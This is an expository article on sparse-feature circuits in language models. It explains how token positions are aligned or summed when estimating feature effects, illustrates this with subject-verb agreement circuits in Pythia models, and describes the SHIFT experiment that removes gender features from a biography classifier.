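# Token positions in sparse-feature circuits: aligning them, summing over them, and what is lost about attention

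## How a circuit of sparse features is built, and where token position enters

A sparse-feature circuit is a graph that describes how a language model produces a particular behaviour. Each node is a feature, which is a direction in the model's internal activations that is active on few tokens and that a person can often describe in words, such as "plural noun" or "start of a relative clause". Each edge has a number that measures how strongly one feature affects another feature or the output. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained neural network performs. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) named these graphs and introduced a procedure for finding them without a prior guess about the mechanism.

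Language models process text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same feature can be active at several tokens in a prompt. Anyone building the graph has to decide whether "plural noun" at the second token and "plural noun" at the fifth are two nodes or one. That decision determines which prompts a circuit can cover and how much it can show about information moving between tokens.

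### One vector per token position

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, keeps a separate vector for every token position and updates these vectors layer by layer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the update at position t in layer l as two steps:

$$x_{mid}^{(l,t)} = x_{pre}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\big(x_{pre}^{(l,t)};\, x_{pre}^{(l,1:t)}\big)$$

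$$x_{pre}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{mid}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{mid}^{(l,t)}\big)$$

The first step adds the outputs of the layer's attention heads, and the second adds the output of its MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network. Both steps only ever add, so the vector at a position is a running sum of everything that earlier layers contributed there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. (In the Pythia family of open models, which several of the experiments below use, the MLP takes the same input as the attention heads. This changes nothing about position.)

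At position t, the MLP reads only the vector at t, while attention reads the vectors at positions 1 to t. No other part of the model reads earlier positions, so one token can influence the computation at another only through attention. For example, after the prompt "The secretaries near the cars", the model has to choose between "has" and "have" using the vector at "cars", but the right choice depends on "secretaries", so some attention head has to carry the subject's number across. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) traces this transfer in Pythia-1B to a single head, head 7 of layer 13, which carries the number feature from the subject's position to the position where the model predicts the verb. None of the relevant heads moves information from either occurrence of "the".

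For one head, let i be the destination position and j a source position. The head multiplies each source vector by a value matrix, takes a weighted sum over sources, and multiplies the result by an output matrix:

$$h(x)_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_O W_V\, x_j$$

The weights A form the attention pattern, and they come from a second computation inside the same head. The head forms a query vector at the destination and a key vector at each source. The dot product of the two is the attention score, and the softmax function turns all the scores for one destination into positive weights that sum to 1:

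$$s_{ij} = (W_Q x_i)^\top (W_K x_j), \qquad A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{k \le i} e^{s_{ik}}}$$

(Actual models also divide the scores by a constant.) In the terms of Elhage and colleagues, the query-key (QK) circuit determines where a head attends, and the output-value (OV) circuit determines what the head copies from there. Given the attention pattern, the head's output is a linear function of the source vectors, so it can be split into one contribution per feature. The pattern itself is harder to split this way because it depends on products of two vectors, then on exponentials, then on a denominator that sums over every source position.

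### Features, error nodes and transcoders

The individual coordinates of these vectors, the neurons, are the obvious candidates for nodes. Many of them respond to several unrelated things, though, so a graph of neurons can be hard to read. Marks and colleagues instead used sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to rewrite an activation vector x as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \epsilon(x)$$

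Here each v is a fixed unit vector (the feature), f is how active that feature is on this input, b is a constant, and ε is the part of the original vector that the sum doesn't reproduce. Training penalises both reconstruction error and total activation, and the second penalty pushes most of the f's to zero. Pythia-70M, a very small model, has one SAE for the embeddings and, in each layer, one for the attention output, one for the MLP output and one for the residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many features as its input vector has dimensions. The average number of features active on a token ranged from 3 to 215, depending on the component.

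An SAE processes each token position separately but uses the same features at every position, so we can speak of "the same feature" at two tokens.

The error ε accounted for roughly 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in x, which is not negligible. Marks and colleagues kept it in the graph as a separate error node. This makes the decomposition exact, but the error nodes have no description.

SAEs describe the vectors before and after an MLP but leave the MLP itself unchanged. To find how a feature before the MLP affects one after it, a researcher has to trace the effect through many nonlinear neurons, and the result holds only for the prompt studied. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an experiment on one prompt, which may show that a "Polish surname" feature before the MLP activates some feature after it, but not whether English surnames would do the same.

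A transcoder replaces the MLP instead of describing its surroundings. It computes sparse feature activations from the MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output from them:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\, z(x) + b_{dec}$$

The training loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z(x)\|_1$. An SAE has nearly the same form, and the difference is the target: an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder reproduces what the MLP would have done with that input. In exchange, the effect of one transcoder feature on a later one at the same token becomes a product of two factors. One is the earlier feature's activation, which depends on the prompt. The other is the dot product of the earlier feature's decoder vector (the column of $W_{dec}$ that it adds to the stream) with the later feature's encoder vector (the row of $W_{enc}$ that detects it), and this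 depends only on trained weights. When the effect passes through an attention head from source s to destination t, Dunefsky and colleagues obtain a similar expression:

$$A_{ts}\,\big(W_{OV}^\top f_{enc}\big) \cdot x_s$$

The OV circuit appears in full. The whole QK circuit has shrunk to a single number, $A_{ts}$.

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended the idea to cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They used these transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show the linear effects of active features on later features and on the output for a single prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) instead builds its feature circuits from ordinary per-layer transcoders. Attribution graphs also contain error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming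 ones, so a backward trace stops when it reaches one. On a deliberately garbled request for malware, almost every node at the garbled tokens was an error node, and Ameisen and colleagues could not trace the source of the model's refusal.

Learned features may be less necessary than this history suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that MLP neurons give circuits as sparse as those from SAE features, if the activations are taken before the MLP's final projection rather than from its output. They too count the same unit at two token positions as two nodes, so using neurons would not remove the problem of position.

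### The indirect effect and its two estimates

Hundreds of features are active on even a short prompt, and most have little to do with the behaviour under study. The usual measure of a node's importance is its indirect effect. It needs a metric m computed from the model's output, and in the simplest case a pair of prompts that differ in one respect. For "The teacher" (the clean prompt) and "The teachers" (the patch prompt), m could be log P("are") − log P("is"). The indirect effect of a node a is then

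$$IE(m; a) = m\big(x_{clean} \mid do(a = a_{patch})\big) - m(x_{clean})$$

The "do" notation describes an intervention. The researcher runs the model on the clean prompt, sets a to the value it took on the patch prompt, and lets the model recompute everything downstream. If that one substitution shifts the model's output strongly from "is" towards "are", the node matters for this pair of prompts.

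Computed directly, this takes one run of the model per node. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, proposed a linear approximation that covers every node at once:

$$\hat{IE}_{atp} = \nabla_a m\big|_{a = a_{clean}} \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

One forward pass on each prompt gives the activations, and one backward pass gives all the gradients. Nanda estimates that this makes testing every attention head at every position of a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 XL about 30,000 times faster. He patches in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, but the algebra is the same. He presents the technique as a way to generate hypotheses that should then be checked with slower methods.

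The approximation assumes that m changes linearly as a moves from its clean value to its patch value. Suppose instead that m = max(0, a − 0.5), with a = 0 on the clean prompt and a = 2 on the patch prompt. The true effect is 1.5, but the slope at a = 0 is zero, so the estimate is zero and the circuit omits a feature that matters. Nanda reports that the method works well on small pieces of the model, such as the output of one head, and badly on an entire residual-stream vector. Marks and colleagues compared estimates with exact effects on 30 prompts and found the estimates mostly accurate for SAE features and errors, but too low in the first layer's MLP and the early residual stream.

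Their remedy was integrated gradients, which takes the slope at several points between the two values and averages:

$$\hat{IE}_{ig} = \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\alpha} \nabla_a m\big|_{\alpha a_{clean} + (1-\alpha) a_{patch}}\Big) \cdot (a_{patch} - a_{clean})$$

with N = 10 and α running over 0, 0.1, and so on up to 0.9. In the example above the slope is 1 at eight of the ten points and 0 at the other two, so the estimate is 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, close to the true 1.5. (Marks and colleagues print the formula without the factor 1/N; Arora and colleagues include it, and without it every effect would come out ten times too large.) The price is computing time. Each point needs its own gradient, and two nodes cannot share a pass if one lies downstream of the other, so the cost grows with N and with the depth of the model.

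Ordinary text rarely comes in matched pairs. For single prompts, Marks and colleagues define the effect as the change in m when the node goes to zero:

$$IE(m; a; x) = m\big(x \mid do(a = 0)\big) - m(x)$$

Both estimates also work with 0 in place of the patch value, and the first-order version becomes −a times the gradient at a. A feature that supports the behaviour then gets a negative effect, because removing it lowers m. Arora and colleagues use the opposite sign, which matters only when comparing numbers across the two papers.

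In the single-prompt version, a feature that is inactive on the prompt already has the value zero, so its computed effect is exactly zero, even if its absence matters to the output. With a pair of prompts, a feature that is inactive on the clean prompt but active on the patch prompt can still be included in the circuit.

### Thresholds and faithfulness

With an effect for every node, the builder picks a node threshold and keeps the nodes whose effect exceeds it in absolute size. Edges get similar treatment. The estimated effect of an edge from an upstream node u to a downstream node d is the part of u's influence on m that passes through d:

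$$\hat{IE}(u \to d) = \nabla_d m \cdot \nabla_u d \cdot (u_{patch} - u_{clean})$$

When an edge connects the residual streams of two successive layers, part of the upstream node u's influence on the downstream node d passes through the attention and MLP nodes in between. Those nodes have their own edges, so Marks and colleagues subtract that part to avoid counting it twice. They then remove edges weaker than a set threshold.

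The choice of thresholds is subjective. For verb agreement across a relative clause ("The athlete that the managers like…"), Marks and colleagues set the node threshold at 0.1 to keep the number of nodes manageable for annotation, which left 86 nodes. Ameisen and colleagues instead prune by cumulative influence, using thresholds they call arbitrary. They keep the nodes that account for about 80 per cent of the total influence on the output, and then the edges that account for about 98 per cent of the remaining influence. This typically reduces the number of nodes by a factor of 10 and the number of edges by a factor of 500.

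Faithfulness measures how much a circuit leaves out. Let m(C) be the average of the metric when every node outside the circuit C sits at its mean value over the dataset, an operation called mean ablation. Let m(M) be the average for the full model and m(∅) the average when all nodes sit at their means. Then

$$\text{faithfulness}(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit that preserves the model's full performance scores 1, and one that does no better than the averages scores 0. Applying the same formula to everything except the circuit tests completeness, for which the ideal score is 0. Marks and colleagues take each feature's mean separately at each token position, which is only meaningful if the positions correspond across prompts. They measure faithfulness from layer 2 upwards because components in earlier layers mostly respond to specific tokens that may not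 recur in the test set.

Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance on the agreement tasks, while circuits of neurons needed about 1,500 to explain half. Arora and colleagues later came close to perfect faithfulness on the same benchmark with only about 200 neurons, using activations from inside the MLP, a better attribution method and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. The figure of fewer than 100 nodes also calls for some caution. The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so a graph small enough for a person to read closely may leave out most of the behaviour it is meant to explain.

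### Why position forces a choice

Each node in the initial graph is a feature or an error at a particular token position. Ameisen and colleagues report on the order of a hundred active features per token, so a ten-token prompt yields roughly a thousand nodes before pruning. An edge between nodes at the same position can run through the residual stream alone, but an edge between different positions must pass through at least one attention head.

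This causes no trouble for a single prompt, but a circuit is normally supposed to explain a behaviour across many prompts, so the builder averages each node's effect over the dataset before applying the thresholds. To do that, the builder has to know which node in one prompt corresponds to which node in the next. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) uses prompts of the form "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", where the model has to complete the second year. If each word is one token, replacing "war" with "Black Plague" moves everything after it one position to the right, so position 4 holds "lasted" instead of "from". A feature's effects at position 4 in the two prompts then belong to different steps of the computation, and their average describes neither. The longer prompt also has a final position that the shorter one lacks.

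Ten prompts of ten different lengths therefore give ten graphs whose nodes do not match. Making the prompts the same length would not be enough to fix this because, as Haklay and colleagues point out, each position must also have the same meaning in every example.

Researchers handle token position in two basic ways. They can align positions by using prompts built on one template and averaging each feature separately at each position. Or they can sum a feature's effects over all the positions of a prompt, so that the feature appears in the circuit only once.

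Even when every token position keeps its own nodes, attribution graphs leave out why a head attended from one token to another. They freeze attention, treating the pattern observed on a prompt as a constant, so they trace only what the head moved between the two tokens.

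## Averaging over prompts whose positions match

When every prompt in a dataset follows the same template, each node has a counterpart in every other prompt. In "The athlete that the managers like" and "The doctor that the pilots hate", token 2 is the subject and token 6 is the last word before the main verb. A feature's effect at token 2 belongs to the same step of the computation in both prompts, so it makes sense to average the two effects. Marks and colleagues call such data templatic. For this data, they treat one feature at two token positions as two nodes, each with its own effect on the output, and average over prompts but not over positions.

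### From single prompts to an averaged graph

Write $f_{i,t}$ for the activation of feature i at position t. For each of N pairs of clean and patch prompts, the builder estimates the indirect effect of every $f_{i,t}$ on the metric m, and then takes the mean over pairs:

$$\overline{IE}(i,t) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \hat{IE}\big(m;\, f_{i,t};\, x^{(n)}_{clean},\, x^{(n)}_{patch}\big)$$

The node (i, t) enters the circuit if the absolute value of this mean exceeds the node threshold. Error nodes go through the same steps. For an edge from feature i at position s to feature j at position t, the builder averages the edge estimate in the same way:

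$$\overline{IE}\big((i,s)\to(j,t)\big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_{j,t}}\cdot\frac{\partial f_{j,t}}{\partial f_{i,s}}\cdot\big(f_{i,s}^{patch}-f_{i,s}^{clean}\big)$$

Each term uses the activations and gradients of pair n. Edges between successive residual streams also get the correction for intermediate nodes. A separate threshold then removes weak edges.

Because effects are averaged before the threshold is applied, a node must have a consistent effect across pairs to be included in the circuit. Suppose a "plural noun" feature has effects of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.4 at the subject in three pairs, and 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1 at the other noun. The means are 0.4 and 0, so with a threshold of 0.1 the circuit includes the feature only at the subject, although using the first pair alone would have included it at both nouns. Averaging also reduces the measured effects of features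 that respond to particular words. If "athlete" is the subject in one pair out of sixteen, a feature active only on "athlete" has a mean effect one sixteenth as large as its effect in that pair.

The sign of m also matters when averaging, because some pairs change a singular subject to a plural one and others do the reverse. Marks and colleagues define m for each pair as the log-probability of the verb that fits the patch prompt minus that of the verb that fits the clean prompt. Turning a "plural noun" feature on in a singular prompt then raises m, and so does turning it off in a plural prompt. With a fixed metric, such as log P("are") − log P("is"), the two effects would have opposite signs and largely cancel in the average.

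Only attention moves information between positions, so most edges in the averaged graph connect nodes at the same position. Once the builder subtracts the paths through intermediate nodes, every transfer of information between tokens appears as an edge into an attention-output node, with a specific source position s and destination position t.

### Four kinds of agreement

Marks and colleagues tested the procedure on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, using four sentence structures. The two prompts in each pair differ only in whether the noun that governs the verb is singular or plural.

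| Structure | Clean prompt | Patch prompt | Fitting verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | The parents | The parent | are / is |
| Within a relative clause | The athlete that the managers | The athlete that the manager | like / likes |
| Across a relative clause | The athlete that the managers like | The athletes that the managers like | does / do |
| Across a prepositional phrase | The secretaries near the cars | The secretary near the cars | have / has |

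In the structures that place other words between the subject and verb, the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject. A model that matched the verb to that noun would then choose the wrong verb form.

The evaluation also relies on the template, because each ablated node takes its mean value at its own position. A feature at token 3 of the relative-clause prompts, for example, takes its average value on "that". Ablation therefore removes only the information that distinguishes one prompt from another. The ablated model's score is what the model could achieve with information about the kind of sentence but not the particular words. If the means were pooled over all positions, each ablated node would instead take an average of its values on nouns, verbs and articles, which may not resemble anything the model normally computes.

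Comparing fewer than 100 feature nodes with about 1,500 neurons somewhat overstates the advantage of features, because the feature circuit also includes error nodes, and each of these is a whole vector that can carry far more than one neuron. Marks and colleagues repeated the test without error nodes. Removing those for the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those for the residual stream severely disrupted the model and lowered the best score any circuit could reach. Some of the small circuit's success therefore depends on error nodes, which nobody can describe.

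The completeness test avoids part of this problem. Ablating only a few feature nodes eliminated the model's performance on the task, even with every error node left in place, so the error nodes are not enough for the task without those features. Getting the same result with neurons required ablating hundreds of them.

These scores leave out the earliest layers, where matching positions doesn't help. A template puts "athlete" and "senator" at the same position, but they are still different words, so there is no reason to expect an early feature for one to help with the other.

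### How number reaches the end of a relative clause

The 86-node circuit that Marks and colleagues annotated by hand covers subject-verb agreement across a relative clause. In "The athlete that the managers like", features at "athlete" detect that the subject is singular, and other features at "that" detect the start of the relative clause. At "like", attention brings in the information about the subject, and features that favour singular or plural verb forms use it to raise the probability of "does".

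The researchers divide this into two pathways. In one, embedding and MLP features detect the subject's number and then promote matching verb forms in general. The other begins the same way, but features that mark the boundary of a relative clause or prepositional phrase help move the number to the end of the clause or phrase. In both pathways, information about the number must move from "athlete" to "like" at some point, because the model predicts the verb from the vector at the last token. The researchers identify which features take part in this move only for the boundary pathway.

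These boundary features probably do more than mark a boundary. The word "that" is the same in the clean and patch prompts, so a feature that responded only to the start of a relative clause would have the same activation in both, and its estimated effect would be exactly zero. The boundary features in the circuit must therefore change at least slightly with the number of the subject. At "that", they can do so only because an earlier attention head has moved information from "athlete".

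A graph without positions would show none of this. In the simple structure, "The parents", the subject is also the last token. Marks and colleagues find many of the same features there: detectors of noun number in early layers, which feed promoters of verb number in later ones. This can all happen at a single token, without any transfer. Across a relative clause, the same kinds of features lie four tokens apart. If the nodes had no positions, both circuits would contain a link from "singular noun" to "singular verb form", and the reader couldn't tell that in one of them an attention head had to carry the number past "that the managers". Position-aligned nodes preserve s and t, the two indices needed to state that number moves to the end of the clause.

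The account is still partial, since the circuit's faithfulness is only 0.21. Circuits of this size do not reliably come close to the full model on other behaviours either. Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, applied the same method, with the same SAEs and threshold of 0.1, to garden-path sentences such as "After the politician signed the bill was…". These sentences first suggest one structure and then turn out to have another. One of their circuits had 155 features and a faithfulness of 0.20. The other had 65 features and a faithfulness of 3.48, so it exaggerated the model's preference more than threefold, presumably because it lacked features that weaken that preference. They report that a faithfulness near 1 takes many hundreds of features in Pythia-70M.

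### Other estimates and other units

The agreement results could depend on how Marks and colleagues estimated effects. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) tested this with a different estimate in *RelP*. *RelP* replaces the gradient in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. In the backward pass, it treats several nonlinear parts of the model as constants: the attention weights, the scaling in the normalisation layers and the gating in the MLP's activation function. This removes much of the noise that gradients accumulate in deep models. On a task in which GPT-2 Large has to name the recipient of a gift, the estimates for MLP outputs had a correlation of 0.956 with exact patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching.

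For agreement, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used the same model and SAEs and three of the four structures, leaving out the simple one. They averaged over examples but kept positions separate. About 100 features again accounted for most of the performance, while about 1,500 neurons accounted for half. With RelP, faithfulness was about as high as with ten-step integrated gradients, although RelP needs only two forward passes and one backward pass. It was higher for neuron circuits, and for feature circuits without attention and MLP errors. The finding therefore holds with a different attribution method, but it may not hold with a different model or dictionary, since those stayed the same.

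The figure of 1,500 neurons has held up less well. Marks and colleagues took their neurons from the outputs of model components. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues got circuits about 100 times smaller by using activations from before the MLP's final projection instead of the MLP's outputs. They attribute this to the MLP applying its nonlinearity to each inner activation separately, which favors aligning meaningful quantities with individual neurons. The final projection then mixes the neurons, so no single coordinate of the output has special status.

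With integrated gradients, the inner neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features. RelP closed that gap and produced the circuits of about 200 neurons. Each of the 200 is a neuron at one particular position, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller. Arora and colleagues found each circuit on 300 prompt pairs, tested it on 40 others, and saw the same pattern in two Gemma 2 models. The pattern also held when they gave the method only the clean prompts and measured effects against zero. Those prompts still came from the four templates, so the method still relied on matched positions even though it no longer needed matched pairs.

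A small circuit of neurons can still be hard to interpret. Marks and colleagues asked people from a community of machine-learning researchers to rate the interpretability of units from 0 to 100. Features from the agreement circuit averaged 62, and neurons from the corresponding circuit averaged 30. Those neurons were of the less favourable kind, so the ratings don't show how interpretable the inner ones are. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. The edges are even more numerous. When Arora and colleagues pruned edges instead of nodes, they needed about 100,000 edges to exceed 80 per cent faithfulness.

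### An agreement circuit with named positions

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* describes a much smaller circuit, for agreement across a prepositional phrase in Pythia-1B. The researchers named the positions in advance by their role in the sentence. In "The guard near the doctors", "guard" is the subject position, "near" the preposition position and "doctors" the prediction position. They scored the MLP neurons at these positions with RelP on 400 prompt pairs, added a few candidates from another method, and pruned the resulting 21 neurons to 18. Ten of the 18 act at the subject position, in layers 1 to 12, and eight at the prediction position, in layers 14 and 15. Head 7 of layer 13 connects the two groups by carrying the subject's grammatical number to the prediction position.

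Two interventions measure how much the circuit controls. Both use the gap in log-probability between the correct verb and its alternative, which averages 3.48 for the intact model. When the researchers set the circuit to its mean activations, the gap shrank to 0.76:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{3.48 - 0.76}{3.48} \approx 78\%$$

When they gave the circuit the activations from the sentence with the opposite number, the gap became −2.29, where a complete reversal would be −3.48:

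$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{3.48 - (-2.29)}{3.48 - (-3.48)} \approx 83\%$$

These percentages aren't comparable with the faithfulness of 0.21 for the relative-clause circuit. Faithfulness is measured by ablating everything outside the circuit, whereas the intervention here affects only the circuit. A fairer comparison is with all the MLP neurons in the same layers and positions, plus the same head. That set scores 83 and 88 per cent, which is only slightly better, with about 6,000 times as many neurons.

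The circuit leaves out the first layer's MLP at the subject because ablating it badly damages the prediction. The researchers suspect that this MLP builds the number feature that later neurons pass along. Marks and colleagues began their measurements at layer 2 for a related reason, so neither study explains how the model determines whether a particular noun is singular or plural.

Named positions also allow a direct test of a transfer between them. The researchers exchanged what the head reads from one source position at a time and measured how far this shifted the verb. The score was 0.38 for the subject, 0.18 for the preposition, 0.02 for the second noun and 0.002 for "the". The preposition is the same word in both prompts of a pair, so any information about grammatical number there must have arrived through an earlier attention head. The model therefore seems to use an indirect route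 through "near" as well as the direct one from "guard". The indirect route contributed almost nothing early in training and grew later. The 18-neuron circuit includes no neurons at the preposition, and the researchers don't claim that the circuit is the complete mechanism.

A single direction in the head's value output accounts for about 71 per cent on both measures, slightly more than the whole head does. The number of neurons needed became small only after long training. After 2,000 steps, the model already chose the right verb for 99 per cent of the pairs, but reaching 50 per cent on both measures took an estimated 555 neurons at the subject position. By the end of training, at 143,000 steps, it took about 31, and the main attention head had also changed.

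### What matching positions costs

The most immediate restriction is on vocabulary. Dataset builders choose words that the tokenizer leaves whole, because a noun split in two would shift every later token. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* uses 16 subject nouns and only single-token verbs. It later tests 13 other nouns and 36 other verb pairs, but these are also single tokens. The results therefore hold for new common words but give no evidence about names, technical terms or other words that the tokenizer splits.

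Optional words cause the same shift. In "The tall guard near the doctors", token 2 is "tall", so a dataset averaged by token number has to include an adjective in every prompt or in none. Naming positions by role helps. Some prepositions in the Pythia-1B study, such as "in front of", have several tokens, and the researchers used the last one. Haklay and colleagues extend naming by role to labelled spans of text. But this approach requires finding the subject, the preposition and the last word in every prompt, which is easy when a template generated the sentence and laborious otherwise.

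A circuit may also apply only to the template that produced it. Neither the nodes nor the position-specific averages of one template fit another, so Marks and colleagues built a separate circuit for each structure. The circuits for the relative clause and the prepositional phrase share more than 85 per cent of their features, which suggests that the model handles both in much the same way. The circuits have to be compared by feature or role rather than by position, because the last token is the sixth in one template and the fifth in the other.

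The best evidence that such circuits generalise comes from Pythia-1B. The 18 neurons and one attention head transferred to other sentence structures when they were tied to roles instead of token positions. Necessity was 86 per cent and sufficiency 89 per cent for structures like "The guard that liked the doctor", compared with 76 and 80 per cent for "The guard that the doctor liked". On 80 Wikipedia sentences, for which the researchers wrote versions with the opposite grammatical number by hand, necessity was 73 per cent and sufficiency 82 per cent.

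The circuit also held under most of the researchers' changes to the original template, but it failed when they added an adverb at the end, as in "The guard near the doctors often". The adverb changes the kind of word at the prediction position but not the subject or the correct verb. The circuit's eight neurons at that position were identified from prompts in which that word was always a noun, and nothing in the template showed that this mattered.

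## Summing a feature's effects over all positions

Most text follows no template. The word "she" may come third in one biography, thirtieth in another, and not at all in the next. For data like this, Marks and colleagues add up a feature's effects over all the tokens of a prompt and then average these totals over prompts, so each feature appears in the circuit once, with no token position.

### The rule and the order of its steps

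The rule usually works with single prompts and zero-ablation. The builder estimates the effect of feature i at every position t of every prompt, where prompt n has $T_n$ tokens, and computes

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T_n} \hat{IE}\big(m;\, f_{i,t};\, x^{(n)}\big)$$

The feature enters the circuit if the absolute value of $S_i$ exceeds the node threshold. Tokens where the feature is inactive contribute zero, so prompts can have any length. The same rule applies to error nodes, so each model component has one error node instead of one per token. Marks and colleagues also sum edges over positions. They used the rule on thousands of behaviours that a clustering algorithm had found in a large text corpus.

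The builder adds a feature's signed effects over positions, averages the sums over prompts, and only then takes the absolute value, so positive and negative effects can cancel in both the sum and the average. Taking absolute values earlier would produce a different circuit, as would applying the threshold to each position separately and merging the features that remain. For example, a feature with an effect of 0.004 at each of 40 tokens would fail a threshold of 0.1 at every token, but its summed score of 0.16 would pass.

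### What the sum estimates

The summed score approximates the result of a specific experiment, in which a researcher sets the feature to zero at every position of the prompt in a single run. To see this, treat m as a function of the feature's activations at the T positions. A first-order expansion gives

$$m(0,\dots,0) - m(f_{i,1},\dots,f_{i,T}) \;\approx\; -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\partial m}{\partial f_{i,t}}\, f_{i,t}$$

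Each term on the right is the attribution-patching estimate for one position. Their sum is therefore the first-order estimate for editing all the positions together, and $S_i$ is the average of that estimate over the dataset. The sum doesn't count any path twice, because a feature's activations at different tokens all come from the same component in the same layer, so none is downstream of another.

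If m were linear in these activations, the sum would be exact. The second-order terms show what it leaves out. With H for the second derivatives of m, they are

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t} H_{tt}\, f_{i,t}^2 \;+\; \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{s \neq t} H_{st}\, f_{i,s}\, f_{i,t}$$

The terms with a single index t describe how the effect at one position changes nonlinearly as the activation falls to zero, and an exact ablation at that position would capture them. The terms with two indices describe how the effect of removing the feature at one token depends on whether it is still active at another. Ablating one position at a time can't measure these interactions, even if each ablation is exact.

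An example with invented numbers shows how large the gap can be. Suppose a classifier is given a biography in which a "female pronoun" feature is active at four tokens. Each token adds 1 to the log-odds of "nurse", which total 4. The metric m is the loss, −log P("nurse").

| Intervention | Log-odds of "nurse" | Loss | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.018 | – |
| Feature removed at one token | 3 | 0.049 | 0.030 |
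| Feature removed at all four | 0 | 0.693 | 0.675 |

The effects of removing the feature at each of the four positions separately add up to 0.12, less than a fifth of the true joint effect. Any three of the pronouns are enough to keep the classifier confident, so losing one has little effect. The gradient estimate is even lower, at 0.07, so with a threshold of 0.1 the circuit would omit this feature, even though removing it everywhere lowers the classifier's confidence from 98 per cent to about 50 per cent.

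Interactions can also make the estimate too large in magnitude. If a later feature needs evidence from two tokens at once, m may depend on the product of two activations. When both are 1, removing either one lowers m from 1 to 0, so each has an effect of −1 and the sum is −2. But removing both lowers m by only 1.

Integrated gradients can account for interactions, depending on the integration path. If the path scales the feature down at all four tokens together, the estimates add up to the joint effect, apart from the error of using only ten points. In the biography example, they add up to 0.77, reasonably close to the joint effect of 0.675. If the path changes one token at a time, the estimates again add up to only about 0.12.

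Marks and colleagues compared estimated effects with exact ones for one node at one token of one prompt at a time, using prompts from the relative-clause template. The estimates agreed well with the exact effects, but this only weakly supports summing estimates over long texts, because small errors in the same direction add up over many tokens and the number of pairs that can interact grows with the square of the number of active positions.

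### Removing gender from a biography classifier

The sum is the natural score when the researcher intends to change a feature at every position, as Marks and colleagues did in SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). SHIFT is meant for classifiers that rely on an unintended signal when the training data contain no examples that separate that signal from the intended one.

The experiment used Bias in Bios, a dataset of professional biographies labelled with profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The set used to check what the classifier had learned was balanced, with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

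The classifier is a logistic regression on top of Pythia-70M. Its input is the residual-stream vectors from the model's penultimate layer, averaged over all tokens of the biography. In an earlier version of the paper, Marks and colleagues note that using only the final token's vector worked slightly worse.

The researchers then built a circuit for the classifier's performance on its own training data, using the summed rule, zero-ablation and a node threshold of 0.1. The circuit contained 67 features, many of which detect gendered pronouns or names. They examined the texts on which each feature is most active and the words it promotes, and judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession. One of the 55 is active on female-related words in biographies of women and promotes words such as "husband" and "née". They kept others, such as one active on "nurse" and "RN".

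Finally, they set the 55 features to zero. In one variant they also retrained the logistic regression on the same biased training set, using activations from the edited model. These are the results on the balanced set for Pythia-70M, in per cent:

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
| Random features ablated | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 |
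| Neurons chosen with balanced labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 |
| Features chosen with balanced labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| Classifier trained on balanced labels | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The gender column gives the percentage of biographies for which the classifier's answer matches the person's gender, so the ideal is 50. "Worst group" is the lowest profession accuracy among the four groups. The concept bottleneck is an alternative method that gives the classifier only the biography's similarity to each of 20 keywords, such as "hospital" and "tenure".

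The original classifier mostly detected gender. After the ablation, its answers matched gender only 54.0 per cent of the time, and accuracy for the worst group rose from 24.4 to 76.0 per cent. With retraining, it came within three points of a classifier trained on balanced labels, though SHIFT used no such labels.

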